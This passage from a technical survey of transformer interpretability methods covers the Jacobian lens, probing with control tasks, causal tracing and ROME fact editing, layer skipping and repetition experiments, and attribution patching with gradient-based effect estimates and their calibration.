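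Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the middle layers keep a small set of concepts in a form that the model can report and that many later computations can use. They compare this to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists associate with conscious access, but take no position on whether models have subjective experience. The evidence for shared use is mixed. Swapping the concept of France for China changed the answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent, but across 16 kinds of question, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised that to 101.

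The set also covers only a small part of what the network represents. The lens directions active at any one time, typically about 25, accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. Removing the strongest ones across a wide band of layers brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero but barely affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. A grid of lens words would therefore miss much of the processing behind those easier tasks. It also handles concepts badly when no single token names them.

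### Replications and disputes

*J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, reports much the same pattern in a smaller open model, Gemma 3 4B, for a prompt about spiders. "Spiders" appeared in the Jacobian lens at layer 21 of 34 and ranked first from layers 22 to 24. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This result comes from a single prompt, so it can't establish how often the method works.

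Nanda's review in Dehaene and colleagues includes a broader replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, done with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They fitted the lens on only 25 passages. The tests with foreign-language prompts and misspelled words worked, but those on rhyming and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks a weaker model or mistakes in the replication may explain the failures. In the two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. Nanda suspects these questions were too easy. "France" and "Paris" may share a general direction for Frenchness, which a model could combine with "capital city" in one step, without first identifying the country. Nanda accepts the paper's central claim that models store intermediate values in a shared space, but expects the lens to miss some and to produce false positives, which would make it most useful for suggesting hypotheses.

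Results for the Jacobian lens were much less favourable on GPT-2. An independent researcher compared it with the logit lens on 60 prompts, using models with 124 million and 355 million parameters. The logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. The researcher had fitted the Jacobian lens on only 30 passages, but using 150 made almost no difference on the smaller model. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each passage improved the typical rank of the right token in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, still far behind the logit lens.

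The original paper had already reported a similar weakness on Sonnet 4.5, where the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at matching the model's next-token predictions. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the lens is meant to show intermediate steps, and on six sets of prompts with known intermediates, it recovered them more reliably than either alternative. The GPT-2 comparison included no such hidden steps, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. But these points don't fully explain why the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the tokens one to five places further on, since its average includes later positions. The evidence for the lens therefore comes mainly from larger models, and anyone using it on a small one should first check that it can recover steps they already know.

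Even where the words in the grid make sense, the pattern across layers can mislead, because a lens can find more concepts in a layer just because that layer is closer to the lens's target. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. With one set of lenses, the number of concepts found in the model Huginn rose steadily with depth, as if content were building up from one pass to the next, but the later stages were also closer to their lens's target. With lenses aimed at the end of each pass, the count rose within every pass and then dropped. The same problem could affect ordinary transformers. Gurnee and colleagues found almost nothing readable in the first third of their models' layers and say they don't know whether those layers lack such content or are too far from the end for the lens to read it.

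Two mathematical studies examine what the lens selects. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that it favours directions along which a small disturbance grows consistently as it travels through the network. They take no position on the workspace claim. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) find in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that the words the lens lists mostly reflect a few concepts the model may soon produce. In both accounts, a concept's absence from the list is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

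### From readable to used

The Jacobian lens is built from effects on the output, but a concept it lists can still be irrelevant to the current task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, followed by different questions. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the question. Swapping the model's representation of "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it (Gabriel García Márquez became Victor Hugo, for example). When the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish, so that task did not depend on the swapped representation.

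The first question about an ordinary probe is whether its success comes from the network at all, since a flexible probe given enough examples can learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The experimenter assigns every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so that "book" might always be 7 and "run" always 2. Because the labels are arbitrary, nothing in the network's training would lead it to represent them, and a probe can predict them only by memorising which word goes with which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

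Suppose two probes identify parts of speech with 97 per cent accuracy. If one scores 71 per cent on the control task's random labels and the other 93, their selectivities are 26 and 4 points. The second probe could have reached 97 per cent largely by memorising words, so its score is poor evidence about how the network represents grammar. Using a simpler probe or less training data usually helps. But a control task can't show whether the network uses the information. This limitation matters for any probe that recovers an internal quantity, such as a board position in a model trained on game moves or the beliefs in Erramilli's artificial-language transformer.

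Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested the step from readable to used on a task with an exact formula. They trained three 10-layer transformers to find one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$. The digit at position $D$, counting from zero on the right, is

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

For $N = 700$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, dividing 700 by 16 gives 43.75, which rounds down to 43. Dividing 43 by 16 leaves a remainder of 11. Based on the formula, a network might compute $B^D$, then the quotient, then the answer. The networks were 99.83 per cent accurate on combinations of number and base that were absent from training.

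Linear probes seemed to confirm this sequence. At the token that holds $D$, which comes after $N$ and $B$ in the prompt, a probe recovered $B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 1.00 at the first layer probed and the quotient with an $R^2$ of 0.96 at a slightly later layer. The answer was easiest to read near the end of the network, at the positions that produce it, with an $R^2$ of 0.94. A linear model given only the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached only 0.25 for $B^D$ and 0.50 for the quotient. However, probes could also read the intermediate values fairly well from untrained networks with random weights, so some of the information was available without any learning.

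Darade and Thorat then blocked the answer positions from reading the $D$ token. Accuracy was 99.75 per cent when they did this in the last six layers, but fell to 35 per cent when they did it in every layer except the first. The answer positions therefore relied mainly on what they read from the $D$ token in the early layers.

To find out what the answer positions were reading from the $D$ token, Darade and Thorat replaced what they received from it with the corresponding information from a second prompt. For example, a second prompt with $N = 500$ and the same $B$ and $D$ has a quotient of 31.25 and an answer of 15. If the answer positions were reading the quotient, the replacement should change the answer from 11 to 15. The networks always kept their original answer when the second prompt differed only in $N$ or only in $B$. When it differed only in $D$, they switched to the second prompt's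 answer in 99.84 per cent of cases. The answer positions therefore took only $D$ from the $D$ token's activation, although it also contained the quotient.

A better probe could not have revealed this, because the probe correctly decoded what the activation contained. Darade and Thorat suggest that the unused quotient may be a by-product of the architecture. A transformer applies the same MLP weights at every token position, so calculations that help at the answer positions can also run at the $D$ token, where nothing later depends on the result. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the answer positions combine $N$, $B$ and $D$, and the networks may still compute the quotient at those positions.

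## Changing one part at a time

The most direct way to make an effect map is to change each part separately and rerun the network every time. A full sweep of this kind goes as follows:

1. Run the network on a prompt that it answers correctly and save all its activations. This is the clean run.
2. Run it on a corrupted version of the prompt that no longer leads to the right answer.
3. Run the corrupted version again, but give one part its saved activation from the clean run.
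4. Record how far the readout moves back towards its clean value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every part, average the results over many prompts and draw them as a grid, usually with layers along one side and token positions along the other.

The experimenter can also work in the opposite direction, starting from the clean run and removing one part at a time. The two directions can produce very different maps. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. Restoring one in a corrupted run brings the answer back, so both heads get high scores. Removing one from the clean run changes nothing because the other is still there, so both get zero. If the answer needs both heads, removing either one loses the answer, but restoring only one doesn't help. A part can also score close to zero in a removal sweep because later parts compensate for its loss.

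A sweep takes one forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) for every part on every prompt. "The Space Needle is in downtown" has seven tokens in GPT-2 XL, so restoring each of the model's 48 layers at each position takes 336 passes, plus the clean and corrupted runs. Separate grids for the attention and MLP outputs bring the total to 1,010 passes, and a thousand prompts of that length need about a million. Sweeping individual neurons at every position would take more than two million passes for a single prompt. The layers before the change compute the same thing every time, so saving their results roughly halves the work. That helps little when there are so many parts, so experimenters use gradients or change many parts at once.

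### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used such a sweep, which they called causal tracing, to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The right answer to the Space Needle prompt is "Seattle". They corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the initial vectors of the tokens that name the subject, with a spread three times that of the vectors. They then restored the residual stream at one layer and one position and measured the probability of "Seattle". If this probability is 0.80 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.35 after the restoration, the noise has a total effect of 0.75 and the restored state has an effect of 0.30.

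Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 state at the subject's last token (the end of "Needle") recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. The grid showed strong effects in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which was expected because the network produces its answer there. It also showed strong effects in the middle layers at the subject's last token, which was a new finding. There, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

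Restoring a state also gives cleaner input to every later MLP block at that token, so part of the recovery may come from those blocks. To measure this, Meng and colleagues repeated the restorations with the MLP outputs frozen at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs instead did not produce this difference. The
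 early states therefore affected the output mainly through the MLP blocks of the middle layers.

Meng and colleagues concluded that these blocks take in a representation of the subject and add memorised information about it to the residual stream. Attention in later layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP blocks could store any fact equally well. The design used noise instead of a matched prompt and measured probability instead of a logit difference. Zhang and Nanda later advised against both choices, although the results held up under other noise settings.

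To test the conclusion, Meng and colleagues changed the weights. Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP block as a lookup table. A key vector $k$ represents the subject, and $Wk$ is what the block adds to the stream in response. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the experimenter averages the subject's key over several contexts to get $k_*$, searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the network answer "Paris", and changes the matrix to

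$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, so the subject now retrieves the new fact. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it limits changes to other facts in the same table.

On a test with 10,000 facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the intended answer 99.8 per cent of the time. But ordinary retraining of a single layer reached 99.6 per cent, though the change carried over to reworded questions in only 47 per cent of cases. Successfully changing a network's answer is therefore weak evidence about where the old answer was stored.

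### Tracing and editing

If a tracing map shows where a network stores a fact, edits to that fact should work best in the layers where the map is strongest. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on GPT-J, a 28-layer model, with 652 facts that it already knew. They traced each fact separately and then edited it with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time. Their measure of success was the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved:

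$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

An edit that raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.90 scores about 0.9.

The map predicted almost nothing about how well edits would work. At layer 6, where experimenters normally apply ROME in GPT-J, edits did slightly worse on facts with stronger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Tracing effects alone accounted for 1.6 per cent of the variation in edit scores. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent, and adding tracing effects raised this only to 94.8. Many facts had their strongest effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits in layers 4 to 9 could change them.

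These figures leave some room for doubt, because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last. The map therefore had little variation to explain, and much of the 94.7 per cent probably reflects poor results at layer 28. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, with other measures of success and with three other editing methods. They also tried other tasks, including erasing a fact, strengthening it and making the model state it even when noise hides the subject. This last task is the closest to causal tracing, and the tracing effects explained an extra 3 per cent of the variation in it. The effects added no more than 3.2 per cent in any combination of task and method, while the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent on average.

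Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact without changing the place where the network stores it. A strong enough addition from one layer could outweigh what five or ten others contribute to the residual stream. They summarize this as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This fits the conjecture that the middle MLP blocks are interchangeable places to store facts, but it removes the reason to use the map to choose among them. They also note a difficulty with their explanation, which is that arbitrarily reordering a transformer's layers does great damage, so where information enters the stream must matter to some extent.

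If they are right, a tracing map can correctly show which activations carry a fact in a normal run and still be a poor guide to which layer to edit. A successful edit can't confirm the map either, although many studies had used edits for that purpose. Tracing was a better guide to which token to edit. On average, ROME works better at the subject's last token, which tracing had picked out, than at other tokens.

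Later editing methods kept the assumption. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) lists MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET among methods that rely on early and middle MLP blocks to recall facts. The researchers traced a two-layer toy model before applying these methods to it, found higher scores for the first MLP block and edited that block. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) also tried ROME at different layers, both in Mamba, which isn't a transformer, and in Pythia, which is. This is safer because it measures edit success directly at each layer instead of inferring it from a trace.

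The best layer also depends on what the experimenter wants to change. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as "Two months from January is". In one sweep across the layers, they changed the representation of the starting month by adding the average difference between, say, "January" and "February" at that token. In another, they changed the representation at the last token, using the average difference between prompts that lead to different answers. Changing the starting month worked mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers, while changing the last token worked mainly in the last third. Questions about days of the week and clock times showed the same pattern.

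Despite this result, ROME scores highly at late layers of GPT-J, even though it also acts on a token in the question. This is probably because ROME optimises a vector to produce the new answer, however unusual that vector is, while Haim and McNamee used differences that occur between ordinary prompts. An optimised vector may still change the answer at layers where an ordinary difference no longer does.

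### Skipping layers

The residual stream makes it easy to remove a whole layer, because the experimenter can simply pass the stream on as if the layer had added nothing. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, did this with each layer of Llama 3.1 70B in turn, on ten school maths problems. They recorded the change in the output and also in what each later layer added to the stream. If layer $l$ normally adds the vector $c_l$, and adds $\bar{c}_l$ when an earlier layer is missing, the entry for that pair of layers is

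$$\frac{\lVert c_l - \bar{c}_l \rVert}{\lVert c_l \rVert}.$$

If a layer normally adds (3, 4) but adds (3, 1) when an earlier layer is skipped, the change has length 3 and the original has length 5, so the entry is 0.6. Csordás and colleagues kept the largest value over all token positions and prompts, since a layer might depend on an earlier one only occasionally. The model has 80 layers, so 81 runs per prompt fill in a map of 3,160 pairs. The entries measure how much one layer's contribution depends on another, but not interactions, which would require skipping two layers together.

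Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed what many later layers added. Skipping one in the second half changed these additions much less, but affected the output about as much. The layers in the second half therefore seem to contribute to the answer without building much on one another.

In a second sweep, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a chosen token position and measured the effects only after it. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on these later tokens, except for a few layers near the very top. This suggests that the network hardly uses what the second half computes at one token when it processes later ones. The logit lens supports this reading, since its provisional predictions began to resemble the final prediction much more closely from about the middle of the network. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly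 refines the prediction for the current token.

Skipping a layer can affect a distant layer through the layers in between. To find direct dependencies, Csordás and colleagues subtracted one layer's contribution from a later layer's input and kept the rest of the run unchanged. The resulting map was sparser, especially for effects on later tokens, with a few bright pairs of layers in which the two layers were sometimes far apart. These pairs are good candidates for mechanisms that span several layers.

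Taking the maximum over ten prompts selects extreme cases, so the weak effects in the second half are more convincing than the exact size of the strong effects in the first half. Skipping a layer is also a form of zero ablation and has the same drawbacks.

Csordás and colleagues also looked for signs that harder problems use more layers. For 20 problems at each level of difficulty, they calculated an average layer number, weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. This average didn't rise with the difficulty of maths problems or the number of steps in factual questions. But Gurnee and colleagues' lens on Claude Opus 4.5 showed the intermediate results of a calculation appearing in order at increasing depth. The studies used different models, but both findings could hold even for one model. The intermediate results appeared close together in depth, and an average over all layers and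 20 problems could easily miss such a small shift.

Other researchers have removed many layers together, mainly to make models cheaper to run. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) reason that if a model still answers questions without a layer, that layer's weights aren't necessary for storing the knowledge. Csordás and colleagues report that Gromov's team could remove half the layers with little loss on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but not on maths. Gromov's team briefly retrained the shortened models to repair the damage, so the result shows what a repaired network can do without those layers, and the original network may still have been using them.

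Treating a layer as a single part can hide a large difference between its components. *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* reports that removing half of Llama-3-70B's attention layers reduced its performance by only 1.8 per cent, while removing MLP layers severely degraded performance.

### Repeating layers

An experimenter can also run some layers twice. In the blog post *LLM Neuroanatomy*, Ng (2026) describes running a sweep of this kind on the 80-layer model Qwen2-72B at home, using two gaming graphics cards.

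Two oddities had prompted the experiment. In 2023, capable models could answer questions written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and reply in the same code. A hobbyist had also built a working model, Goliath-120b, by alternating blocks of layers from two versions of Llama 2. At one point it fed the output of layer 16 of one version into layer 8 of the other, an arrangement that neither version was trained with. Ng guessed that early layers translate any input into a common internal form, middle layers reason in that form, and late layers translate the result back.

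Each variant in the sweep has a start $i$ and an end $j$. The network runs layers 0 to $j-1$, jumps back to layer $i$ and continues to the end. In a nine-layer network, variant (2, 7) runs layers 0 to 6 and then layers 2 to 8, so layers 2 to 6 run twice. An 80-layer model has 3,240 such variants. On a grid of starts and ends, the variants that repeat a single layer lie along one diagonal, and the variant that repeats the whole network is in the far corner.

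Ng scored every variant on two quick tests. The first had 16 arithmetic problems, such as finding the cube root of a 14-digit number, which the model had to answer without showing any working. Ng gave partial credit for nearly correct digits. The second used EQ-Bench questions about how strongly a person in a given situation would feel various emotions. The best variant overall was (45, 52), which repeats the seven layers from 45 to 51. Repeating many of the blocks that end before about layer 60 improved arithmetic, while repeating the first few layers or almost any of the last 20 made it worse. On the emotion map, by contrast, a patch of variants around (45, 52) improved, and repeating any of the last ten layers had little effect.

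With thousands of variants and so few questions, the top score could be due to luck. If each variant had an independent 50% chance of getting each of 16 questions right, most would get about eight, but the luckiest of 3,240 would almost certainly get at least 14. Ng's variants aren't independent, though, and neighbouring ones often gave similar results, which luck wouldn't produce.

Better evidence comes from tests that Ng hadn't used to choose the block. With the same seven layers repeated, a fine-tuned version of the model ranked first on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard in 2024. Its average score rose by 2.6 per cent. The gains were largest on MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning (17.7 per cent), and on hard maths (8.2 per cent), but its score for following instructions fell by 2.1 per cent.

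Ng later scanned newer models. In GLM-4.7, blocks starting at layer 35 improved arithmetic only if they ended between about layers 43 and 46, and the emotion map showed no similar region of improvement. Ng reports that other models follow the same general pattern with different boundaries, and that no block in smaller models helped with both kinds of test.

Ng also repeated single middle layers, and the model almost always got worse. Ng infers from this and from the sharp edges in the maps that the middle layers form indivisible circuits, whose steps are useful only together.

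*Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) supports one half of this idea, using models trained to run some of their layers repeatedly. Looping layers 9 to 17 as a block raised accuracy on longer reasoning problems from 70.0 to 78.7 per cent. Looping single layers in place, with the same total computation, added only 0.8 to 1.7 points, even though it moved the activations further than looping the block did. Leaving out the block's first and last layers still gave 78.2 per cent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

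Repetition can also help outside the middle layers. Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, found that running the first attention layers two or three times often improved performance considerably across a range of language tasks, with or without further training. Ng found that repeating the first few layers hurt performance. Both results can be right, because Eyal and colleagues repeated only the attention part, whereas Ng repeated attention and MLP together. Eyal and colleagues' result shows that a gain from repeating a block isn't enough to establish that the model reasons there.

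Training also matters. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) found consistent gains from repeating middle blocks in models that had gained layers during training. In experiments with further training, four-layer blocks in the middle were usually the best ones to loop. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) found only limited gains from reusing layers in the small model MobileLLM, which it attributed to the layers not being diverse enough.

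### Reading a gain from repetition

Ng's post prompted a study by Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026). *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* tests the effect of repeating or skipping each block of consecutive layers in Qwen3-8B, measured by accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Once again, repeating a middle block helped, and repeating layers 18 to 22 of 36 helped most. Repeating or skipping blocks that crossed layer 6 ruined accuracy.

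Westerhoff and colleagues then ran a much larger search on maths problems with six models, testing combinations of skips and repeats separately for each problem. On the easiest problems, the unmodified Qwen3-8B scored 48.2 per cent, and the search found at least one successful combination for 88.5 per cent. The search needed the right answer to know when it had succeeded, so the higher figure may overstate the model's hidden ability. When they chose one combination on some problems and tested it on others, the score was again 48.2 per cent.

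Across all six models, the five best combinations together solved 43 per cent of problems, compared with 37 per cent for five random samples from the unmodified model, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. Except in Qwen3-32B, no single combination was clearly better than the normal order, but different combinations helped with different problems. In Qwen3-8B, the 25 most useful changes on one set of problems were spread over many blocks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning happens in a single part of the model.

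Some of the gains had little to do with reasoning. In Qwen3-32B, one fixed combination raised accuracy at the second-easiest level from 51.6 to 62.0 per cent because the model reached its answer before a 50-token limit cut it off. In an earlier setup by other researchers, models often failed to put their answers in the required form, and changing the layer order helped by correcting this. That gain disappeared once Westerhoff and colleagues used a prompt that fixed the problem. They also found that the search corrected wrong answers about 1.5 times as often when these were already close to the right one. They suggest that most successful combinations slightly adjust an answer the model has nearly reached.

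A small adjustment can look like a new ability when performance is measured by accuracy. Suppose a block adds 0.3 to the margin of the right answer each time it runs, and the margin ends at −0.2 in a normal run. Running the block a second time raises the margin to 0.1 and turns a wrong answer into a right one, just by repeating the same adjustment. If the margin were −2, the answer would stay wrong. Accuracy can't distinguish this block from one that carries out another step of reasoning, but the margin and the intermediate states might.

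A higher score shows that a second pass through the block helps on that test. It also shows that the block's first layer can use its last layer's output, even though it never received that output in training. The score doesn't show what the block contributes in a normal run, because a repetition sweep adds a pass and never removes the first one. To measure that contribution, the experimenter would have to ablate or patch the block during its only pass. An important block may also gain nothing from a second pass if it completes its computation in the first.

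Ng, who posts as dnhkng, used the phrase "The Language-Agnostic Middle" in the title of the third post in the series for the idea that the network's middle doesn't depend on the language of the input. Better scores on arithmetic and emotions are compatible with that idea, but they would also fit a middle that worked in English. A direct test compares the network's activations on the same content in different forms. MIT's *Like human brains, large language models reason about diverse data* describes research that did this and found that early layers process each language or type of data in its own way, while deeper layers represent them in a common form. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* compared models at different stages of development and found that, over time, a growing share of their language-related neurons were active in several languages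 and these shared neurons became more important to the models' performance. This supports the idea of common representations, but doesn't show that they are the reason repetition works.

### Stages of processing

These sweeps use different methods but suggest a similar sequence, in which early layers assemble the input, middle layers work on its content and late layers form the prediction. Csordás and colleagues describe how Lad and colleagues divide the process more finely into four stages, where the network joins tokens into larger units, builds up features, gathers candidate predictions and sharpens the final one. Lad and colleagues also found that skipping layers did the most damage near the beginning and end of the network.

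The boundary before the last stage varies. Haim and McNamee put it at about two-thirds of the depth. In Qwen3-8B, skipping layers stopped being harmful after layer 25 of 36, or 69 per cent. In Qwen2-72B, repeating layers began to harm arithmetic at about 75 per cent. Csordás and colleagues found their main change near the middle. Part of the spread must come from differences in what was measured. A layer can stop influencing later tokens well before a push on the current token's prediction becomes effective, so these two tests can give different boundaries even in the same model.

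*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that the measured importance of layers changed with the task, the metric and the model. A single depth map is therefore weak evidence for a "reasoning region", although agreement among several tests on the same model would be stronger evidence.

Relative depth seems to be a better guide than layer number when comparing models of different sizes. Csordás and colleagues trained linear conversions from every layer of a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to every layer of one with 14 billion. The conversions worked best between layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway up each model. The researchers infer that the deeper model spreads much the same computation over more layers, in smaller steps. If so, skipping one layer removes less of the computation in a deep model than in a shallow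 one, and the deeper model's map can have weaker entries even if the computation as a whole matters just as much.

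## Estimating the whole map from gradients

A sweep needs a separate run for every part, so mapping every neuron in a large network this way is impractical. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together, using the slope of the readout with respect to each activation. Nanda introduced it in *Attribution Patching* as a fast linear approximation to ordinary patching.

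### One backward pass for every part

The slopes come from backpropagation, a procedure used to train neural networks. It starts at the output and works back through the layers, using the chain rule to find how fast the output changes with each earlier number. Training uses the slopes for the weights, but the same backward pass gives a slope for every activation. Together these slopes form the gradient.

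Suppose a part has activation $a$ on the original prompt and $a + \delta$ on the second prompt, and let $M$ be the readout as a function of that activation. Taylor's theorem splits the effect of patching into

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \dots$$

The first term multiplies each slope by the change in the matching activation and adds up the results. Attribution patching keeps only this term. The Hessian matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives, which measure how fast each slope changes as each activation changes.

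For example, suppose a part's activation $(a_1, a_2)$ is (1, 2), and the rest of the network computes the readout $a_1^2 + a_1a_2$ from it. The slopes are $2a_1 + a_2 = 4$ and $a_1 = 1$. If patching changes the activation to (2, 3), attribution patching predicts a rise of $4 + 1 = 5$. The readout actually rises by 7, from 3 to 10, so the dropped terms account for the missing 2.

Two forward passes, one for each prompt, give every $\delta$, and one backward pass gives every slope. Each pair of prompts therefore needs the same three passes whether the map has a hundred parts or a billion.

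### Where the slope misleads

The estimate can fail badly when the readout saturates, meaning that it stops changing once an activation is large enough. For example, $\tanh(h)$ rises steeply near zero and levels off at 1. Its slope at $h = 0$ is 1, so raising $h$ from 0 to 0.1 should change the output by 0.1, which is almost exactly right. Raising $h$ from 0 to 2 should change the output by 2, but this is an overestimate, since the real change is 0.96. Starting from $h = 2$ gives an underestimate instead. The slope there is only 0.07, so the predicted effect of lowering $h$ to 0 is −0.14, while the real effect is −0.96.

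Attention heads saturate too. A head compares a "query" vector from the current token with a "key" vector from each token it can read, and converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.001 and patching its key raises its score by 10. The slope predicts a new weight of about 0.011, but the actual weight is about 0.96. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching missed many important keys and queries in Pythia-12B. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all keys and queries together takes less compute than two forward passes.

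Kramár and colleagues also found failures caused by cancellation. Suppose a part adds 1.00 to the readout directly but causes later layers to subtract 0.90, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate becomes $1.00 - 0.99 = 0.01$, and an important part may look irrelevant. They repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. This disrupts the cancellation, but the average no longer shows whether the part raises or lowers the readout.

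Experimenters often use attribution patching to shortlist the parts with the highest estimates, then actually patch those parts. This removes parts whose estimates were inflated, but it can't recover a part whose estimate was too low to make the list.

A slope from further along the path is often more accurate. For the change from $h = 2$ to 0, the slope at the midpoint is 0.42, which gives an estimate of −0.84. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that estimates from midpoint gradients came close to the true effect of patching a whole state. Its theory predicts that when a test set includes each pair of prompts in both directions, the error of the usual estimate is about twice that of the midpoint estimate and has the opposite sign.

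Integrated gradients extends this idea by averaging the slopes at several points between the old and new activations. With two points, $h = 1.5$ and 0.5, the estimate is −0.967, and the true effect is −0.964. As the number of points grows, the estimate approaches the exact effect. But each point requires a forward and backward pass, and to isolate one part's effect, the experimenter has to move that part alone. Ten points for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B come to 10,240 backward passes per prompt, more than it would take to patch every head directly. Moving all the parts together requires only ten backward passes, but the scores then mix each part's effect with its interactions with other parts.

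### How large a change to make

An experimenter without access to gradients can still estimate slopes by making a small change, measuring the response and dividing by the size of the change. Erramilli's error bound shows why the change should be neither too large nor too small. The second-order term in Taylor's theorem grows with the square of the push, so the curvature error is still proportional to $\varepsilon$ after the division. A fixed error $\tau$ in the measured difference, for instance from rounding, becomes $\tau/\varepsilon$ and grows as the push shrinks. Leaving aside the sampling error that doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$, the total is at most

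$$\tfrac{1}{2}L\kappa^2\varepsilon + \frac{\tau}{\varepsilon},$$

where, as before, $L$ limits the curvature and $\kappa^2$ reflects how far the masks move the activations. Setting the derivative with respect to $\varepsilon$ to zero gives the best size, $\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{2\tau/(L\kappa^2)}$.

If $L\kappa^2 = 0.02$ and $\tau = 0.04$, the best push size is $\sqrt{0.08/0.02} = 2$, where curvature and measurement error each contribute 0.02 to a total error of 0.04. Pushes of 0.5 and 8 both have a total error of 0.085, of which 0.08 is magnified measurement error for the smaller push and curvature for the larger. A push four times too small is therefore as bad as one four times too large. Because of the square root, quadrupling the measurement error only doubles the best size.

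A backward pass avoids this trade-off because it calculates the slopes without subtracting two noisy measurements. But this bound concerns the accuracy of the slopes, and even perfect slopes may poorly predict the effect of a large push. Finding out what a push of size 8 does requires at least a few measurements at that size.

### Calibrating the map with a few real changes

If saturation shrinks every response by about the same proportion, one number can correct the whole map. Suppose the gradient predicts responses of 1.0, 0.5 and −0.8 to three joint changes, and the measured responses are 0.72, 0.34 and −0.55. The factor that fits best by least squares is

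$$g = \frac{1.0 \times 0.72 + 0.5 \times 0.34 + 0.8 \times 0.55}{1.0^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.8^2} \approx 0.70.$$

The experimenter then multiplies every entry in the map by 0.70 and tests it on other changes.

Erramilli tried this on the 32-part transformer trained on two hidden Markov models, using pushes of size 5 and 8. He paired each of three batches of sequences with each of three sets of 128 masks, and held out 32 masks in each set for the final test. He compared the method with sparse recovery, which fits the map to the responses to joint changes and assumes that only a few parts matter. The table gives the average $R^2$ on held-out changes.

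| Size of push | Gradient map | With one fitted factor | Sparse recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.963 | 0.965 |
| 8 | 0.818 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

At size 8, the uncorrected map overestimated the responses because the network had begun to saturate, and a single correction factor removed most of the error. Factors fitted on two batches of sequences and tested on the third did almost as well, with an average of 0.959. Calibrating with only eight real changes gave 0.948 at size 8, and sixteen gave 0.955. These results come from one small network with one fixed set of directions. In some of the nine combinations, sparse recovery still did better even after the map was calibrated with 96 changes.

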